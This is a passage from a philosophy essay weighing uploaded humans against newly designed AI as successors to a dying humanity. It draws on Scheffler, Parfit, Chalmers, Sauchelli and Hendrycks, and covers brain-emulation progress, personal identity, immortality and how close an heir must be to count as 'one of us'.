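The charge is harder to answer when people create new beings in order to give their own lives meaning, as Danaher suggests we have reason to do. Most future humans will exist whatever we think about the meaning of our lives, but these beings would exist because we wanted something from them. Their makers also could not say, as Scheffler does, that their successors already mattered to them, unless they saw the new beings as part of something they already loved.

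People have faced a version of this problem with human children. In 1990 Abe and Mary Ayala, a California couple, had a baby partly in the hope that she could donate bone marrow to their teenage daughter, who had leukemia. Some critics accused them of using the baby as a means. The Ayalas said they would love her whether or not her marrow matched, which is close to Scheffler's reply. Her marrow did match, but many people find the case acceptable because the Ayalas were ready to be good parents even if the plan failed.

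The makers of AI heirs could meet the same standard. If the heirs had no interest in our science or art, their makers would have to keep treating them well and let them pursue something else. A company would fail this standard if it planned to switch off heirs that lost interest, or if it made losing interest impossible. Beauvoir gives a further reason to leave the heirs free. She thought that every goal we reach is only a starting point that other people may build on or ignore, and that our projects survive us through other people's freedom. On her view, heirs who had no choice about continuing our work would not give it the kind of future we need.

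People who want their successors to give their lives meaning also have a reason of their own to treat them well. Nyholm proposes meaningfulness as a fifth reason for caring about later generations, and argues that harming them can give our lives what he calls "anti-meaning". His examples include the risks of powerful AI. A man who spent his career building conscious heirs, but left them in misery because he thought mainly about his legacy, might have made his life less meaningful than if he had built nothing.

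## Uploaded humans compared with newly designed AI

People who love humanity may feel nothing for a machine that nobody has built yet, but an upload would begin with the memories and attachments of someone they might know, so uploads seem the more natural heirs. Whether they are depends on what uploading does to a person and what happens to the uploads afterwards.

### How uploading would work

The usual proposal is to scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick, image the slices, and trace every neuron and connection to build the model. This would destroy the brain. A scanner that left the brain intact, if anyone could build one, would leave the original person alive alongside the copy. Another proposal is gradual replacement, in which doctors would swap neurons for artificial parts a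 few at a time while the patient continued to live normally.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might write exactly like her, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain. If you asked about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, the model would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would either remember or report that it couldn't.

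By this standard, the digital versions of himself that Cowen hopes to leave through his writing would be newly designed AIs that had studied one person very closely. Like Lavazza and Vilaça's robots, they would not be uploads.

The shortage of information matters less if we care about a culture rather than a person. For example, any careful reader can learn Euclid's geometry from the *Elements*, even though nobody could reconstruct his childhood from it.

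### How far brain emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten features, and none scored highly on all ten. The table shows their assessment of the field as of September 2025.

| Animal | Wiring | Recorded activity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons at once | Reproduce basic behaviors |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of adult male and female brains | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
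| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80 percent of the brain | Reproduce some responses to moving surroundings |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter, with about 120,000 neurons | Up to a million neurons, about 1 percent of the brain | Detailed circuits from parts of the cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimeter, about 0.00007 percent of the brain | Tiny areas, in hospital patients | Human-sized networks of very simplified neurons |

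Researchers had fully checked only 104 neurons in the human sample. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each, a map would cost about $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace. The images would take up at least two billion terabytes.

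Working out how each neuron behaves may be a harder part of uploading a human than money or storage. Researchers can study dead tissue for as long as they like, but they can record activity only in a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer each neuron's behavior from its structure, a problem that was still unsolved.

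Newly designed AI is already proving famous theorems. An infertile humanity would probably have AI heirs to choose from well before it had uploaded humans. The same AI might speed up brain research, though, since AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons.

### Survivor, successor or copy

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. Many people would regard this as a fast way to travel. In another version, the scanner leaves him alive and he can talk to his replica, but he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. In this case, it is hard to believe that he will survive as the replica on Mars. Parfit concluded that whether the replica is him matters less than we think. He thought having a replica was about as good as ordinary survival, because what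 matters is that someone will have his memories, intentions and character.

David Chalmers applied similar reasoning to uploads in "The Singularity" (2010). If a scanner copied Dave and left him unharmed, the digital Dave would seem to be somebody else, and killing the original could hardly change that. But suppose doctors replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with a device that does the same job. It is hard to pick a month in which he dies, so he seems to survive all hundred months. If he can survive a replacement that takes a hundred months, perhaps he can also survive one that takes an hour. Chalmers leans toward thinking that gradual uploading would preserve a person, and is less sure about sudden uploading.

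Scheffler's view is further from Parfit's. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he finds it "incredible" to deny that each of us is a subject who persists over time. In a passage that Cholbi quotes, he attributes much of our fear of death to panic at the thought that this subject will cease to exist. If he is right, someone about to be scanned for uploading has something to fear even if her memories and character are certain to continue.

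Whether an uploaded person is the same person as the original matters much less to someone looking for heirs than to someone who wants that person to survive. A composer who hopes that pianists will play his sonatas after his death has no reason to care whether an uploaded pianist is the same person as the original. A perfect copy would play them just as well and, assuming it was conscious, with as much feeling. The pianist's mother would care a great deal, because she wants her daughter to live, and someone who only remembers being her daughter might not comfort her at all.

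### Who "we" are

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli argues that who "us" refers to in warnings that AI could wipe us out depends on what kind of thing each of us is. People who give these warnings usually assume that everyone knows the answer. According to animalism, we are human organisms. If so, an upload of you is not you, and we have died out in a world containing only uploads. According to the psychological approach, we are minds or selves, which might survive without their original bodies.

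Most people concerned about extinction don't want "us" to mean only *Homo sapiens*, since our descendants may evolve into another species. Sauchelli therefore considers widening "us" to cover organisms with the right relation to *Homo sapiens*. But this still excludes uploads, so transhumanists who hope to live on in a computer can't consistently use this definition to say what human extinction is.

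Animalism also gives an odd result in one of Sauchelli's cases, in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. An animalist has to count this as extinction even if the procedure succeeds, everyone remembers their lives, and some people later return to biological bodies. On the psychological approach, they have survived. But if continuous memory is essential to us, as on that approach, an event that broke the continuity of everyone's memories would threaten our existence even if it killed nobody.

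Animalists have to deny that a newly designed AI could be one of us. Sauchelli thinks some versions of the psychological approach allow it, if the AI has the right mental states, perhaps including consciousness, and those states do not require a biological brain. In that case, AIs might count as our unusually gifted relatives. Sauchelli doubts that current systems qualify, largely because it is unclear whether digital minds can have our kind of consciousness.

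An upload can claim to be one of us because it continues a human mind. A newly designed AI doesn't, so it would need some other tie to us, such as having grown up in our culture. Being the same general kind of thing as humans can't be what people mean by "us", because then Crocker's aliens would have been some of us before they ever heard of Earth, and humanity could vanish without our going extinct as long as they were thriving on their own planet. Sauchelli admits that it is hard to find a meaning of "us" wide enough to include our distant descendants and narrow enough to exclude a hostile AI.

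### A last generation that never dies

Suppose everyone in the infertile world uploads, and the uploads live on indefinitely but never create anyone new. If an upload is the same person as the original, everyone has survived but has no successors. If uploading kills the original, everyone has died but left behind someone who remembers their life. A collective afterlife requires *other* people to live on, so the members of this generation get one only if uploading kills them.

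People who died before uploading became available have successors whether uploads are the original people or copies of them. If a woman died the year before, her uploaded friends can still tell stories about her in either case.

This is almost the world that Hiller left blank in his table and suspects many people would prefer to the actual one. Scheffler's conjecture suggests that something would still be missing, but not the same things as in the original infertile world. A mathematician with a problem that needs another century could wait and finish it herself. Playwrights would keep their audience, although after a thousand years it would be familiar with all their techniques. Teachers would be worse off, because everyone who wanted to learn their subject would eventually have learned it.

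Altshuler calls our projects adaptations to our mortality. We can achieve very little in one lifetime, so it makes sense to join projects that others began and others will finish. An upload with unlimited time would have less reason to do this. It could keep up a tradition without training a successor, but it would then miss the part of the satisfaction that comes from handing the tradition on.

### Heirs who need not die

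Scheffler thinks that living forever would damage our values even if new people kept arriving. In his third lecture, *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he argues that it is reasonable to fear death but that we need to die to stay confident that our activities are worthwhile.

Scheffler gives three main reasons. We judge a life by its stages, so learning to read is an achievement at five but not at forty. Ideas such as health, danger, loss and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die at any time and eventually will. And we have to decide what is worth doing because we can't do everything. A man who spends his thirties training as a surgeon gives up careers he will never have time for. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Scheffler finds it "strange and unsettling" that we need our own lives to end and humanity's to go on.

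In the interview with Marshall, Scheffler denies that our need to die conflicts with our need for others to come after us. People who die and leave immortal AI heirs would satisfy both needs, so our own values would be safe. The last generation of uploads would satisfy neither, since its members would not die and nobody would come after them. On his view, mass uploading without new minds would therefore be a particularly bad way to save humanity.

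Scheffler's argument applies most directly to beings who *cannot* die. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher points out that people who want to extend life usually hope instead for bodies that don't age but could still suffer a fatal injury, or for lives that end only when they choose. He largely accepts Scheffler's points about danger and scarcity, but thinks an endless life might still have stages. Some of the argument would also apply to beings who merely need not die, and Danaher describes the change as a bet in which we risk familiar values for unfamiliar ones.

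Scheffler's argument also poses a problem for Danaher's sturdy artificial offspring. Danaher replies that they would still risk accidents and power failures, and might be helpless at first while they learned about the world. In *Star Trek*, the android Lal dies of a design fault, though Data saves her memories in his own brain.

This reply works better for a single android than for a mind with backups. If an upload saves a copy of itself every night, a fatal accident erases at most a day of its experience. It would have to lose every copy at once to die as a human can in a single accident. An upload could therefore be vulnerable in principle and still have little idea of what it is like to risk death on an ordinary drive home on an icy road.

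Altshuler mentions the possibility that values need scarce opportunities rather than scarce time. Someone who lives forever still can't attend two weddings at the same time, but an upload could by sending a copy to each. The upload would still face some hard choices, because copies need computing power and some hosts may not want a guest who also attends a rival's wedding.

An uploaded human would remember having expected to die, and perhaps the night it drove to the hospital to see its father for the last time. An AI trained on human writing would have read thousands of accounts of such nights but would never have had to hurry itself. Over the centuries, though, the upload might forget why it had hurried.

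Scheffler says we have little idea what would matter to immortal beings. Some things might still matter to them. Altshuler's immortals, for example, record the end of every star. But we want heirs who continue some of *our* projects, so having projects of their own isn't enough.

### What each kind of heir inherits

Uploads could have descendants if they made new minds, for instance by growing a child from a digital model of an infant brain. The table compares these descendants with the uploads themselves and with AI trained on human culture, on the assumption that all three are conscious.

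| | Uploads | Descendants of uploads | AI trained on human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One human life, from the inside | Their own digital lives, plus what their parents tell them | Whatever people wrote down or recorded |
| Values | Those of the person scanned, at first | Learned from their parents | Learned from records and shaped by designers |
| Mental likeness | Very close, if the emulation is accurate | Close, if they keep the plan of a human brain | Possibly humanlike in conversation and very different inside |
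| Causal origin | A particular human brain | Parents who were once human | Human engineers and human records |

Descendants of uploaded humans come closest to Scheffler's picture of each generation producing the next. They would have parents and a childhood, and could rebel against the people who raised them. But they would never have had a human body, and after a few generations they would know nobody who remembered having one.

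An upload also knows much less about humanity than a trained AI does. If the only upload were an accountant, it would preserve one whole person but very little of human culture, such as Sanskrit poetry. The AI might have memorized the poetry but have no experience like the accountant's first day at school. A society of both could do more than either alone, because the accountant could tell the AI which descriptions of school match the experience.

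Millions of uploads would preserve more, but only if they came from many different people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson predicted that most uploads would be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive workers. A billion copies of a few hundred ambitious engineers and lawyers would be human in origin but would leave out most of humanity.

### Whether closeness comes in degrees

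In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks proposes a way to measure how closely one being is connected to another. He treats a self as a pattern of information that other beings can carry to some degree. The total value of an outcome to someone with the pattern *u* is the sum, over all beings *i*, of connectedness times well-being:

*S*ᵤ = Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

An egoist sets *c* to 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it to the same value for everyone. Hendrycks wants an approach in between, which divides the credit for each piece of information among all the beings who carry it.

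Suppose a woman's pattern contains 100 equal pieces of information, of which 60 belong to her culture and 40 are private memories. After her death, her upload carries all 100, and three AIs each carry the 60 cultural pieces. If each piece is worth one point, split equally among its carriers, each of the four gets 60/4 = 15 points for the culture. The upload gets another 40 for the memories, so it scores 55 and each AI scores 15.

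The division makes sense for copies. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which leaves the play intact. If the copies live separately for a while, each gains memories that exist nowhere else, so deleting one becomes a real loss.

However, it is an odd measure of closeness to humanity. If engineers build another 56 AIs like the first three, there are sixty carriers, and each AI's score falls from 15 points to 1, even though the original three have not changed. The things we would most like our heirs to share with us, such as music and friendship, count least toward any one heir's score because so many heirs share them. The combined score works better because it stays at 100 as long as someone carries each piece.

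The formula also weighs information by quantity, not importance, so a memorized railway timetable could count for more than a promise to a dying friend. Hendrycks suggests refinements that would filter out random noise, but these wouldn't exclude the timetable because it isn't random.

Hendrycks estimates that, for a typical person, a spouse scores 0.093, a long-term AI companion 0.070, a best friend 0.020 and a foreign stranger less than a trillionth. An upload of that stranger would presumably score no higher. So by this measure, the AI that worked with Ruth for thirty years could be far closer to her than most uploads would be. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative. They depend on informed guesses about how people spend their time, and on the assumption that the AI is sentient.

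He is probably right that closeness comes in degrees, since memories fade gradually and values can overlap in part, but it is much harder to believe that a single number could capture it. One heir may have our memories and another our values, just as a cousin may look more like you than your brother does. The Armenian and the composer could not use such a number to decide which likeness to care about.

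### An upload changed beyond recognition

Suppose the cellist who spent forty years teaching the Bach suites uploads herself. She first removes her stage fright, which nobody would blame her for. Later she removes her boredom, and then her grief. Practice takes up time she could sell, so after a century she weakens her love of music, and eventually she deletes her memories of it to save on storage. Three hundred years after the scan, she spends all her time predicting electricity prices. A newly designed AI that studied with her before she uploaded still plays the suites, argues about the bowing, and teaches them to others.

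The pupil is a better heir for anyone who hopes that the music will go on. The upload has a closer causal link to a human being, and by Chalmers's reasoning about small steps, she may be the same person who used to teach. But surviving as that person would not make her a good heir, and if she is a different person, the teacher has not survived either.

People can change like this without computers. Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears he will lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and asks her to regard him as dead if he ever changes his mind. Most of us would say that the middle-aged landowner is the same man, but his wife might reasonably feel that she owes more to the one who made her promise. Hendrycks similarly distinguishes between an update that lets a mind grow and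 one that replaces it. This distinction can be hard to apply, as in the cellist's case, because each of her changes could look like growth.

A defender of uploads could object that this compares an upload that has changed for the worse with an AI that has not. The AI pupil could also lose interest in Bach, and its designers could quickly rewrite it. This is a fair reason to expect uploads to be the better heirs more often than not, at least early on. The cellist's friends could also keep the original scan and restore her as she was on the day she uploaded. She would then exist alongside her later self, an electricity trader who remembered nothing about the cello. But someone would have to want to restore her, and after three hundred years that might well be her AI pupil.
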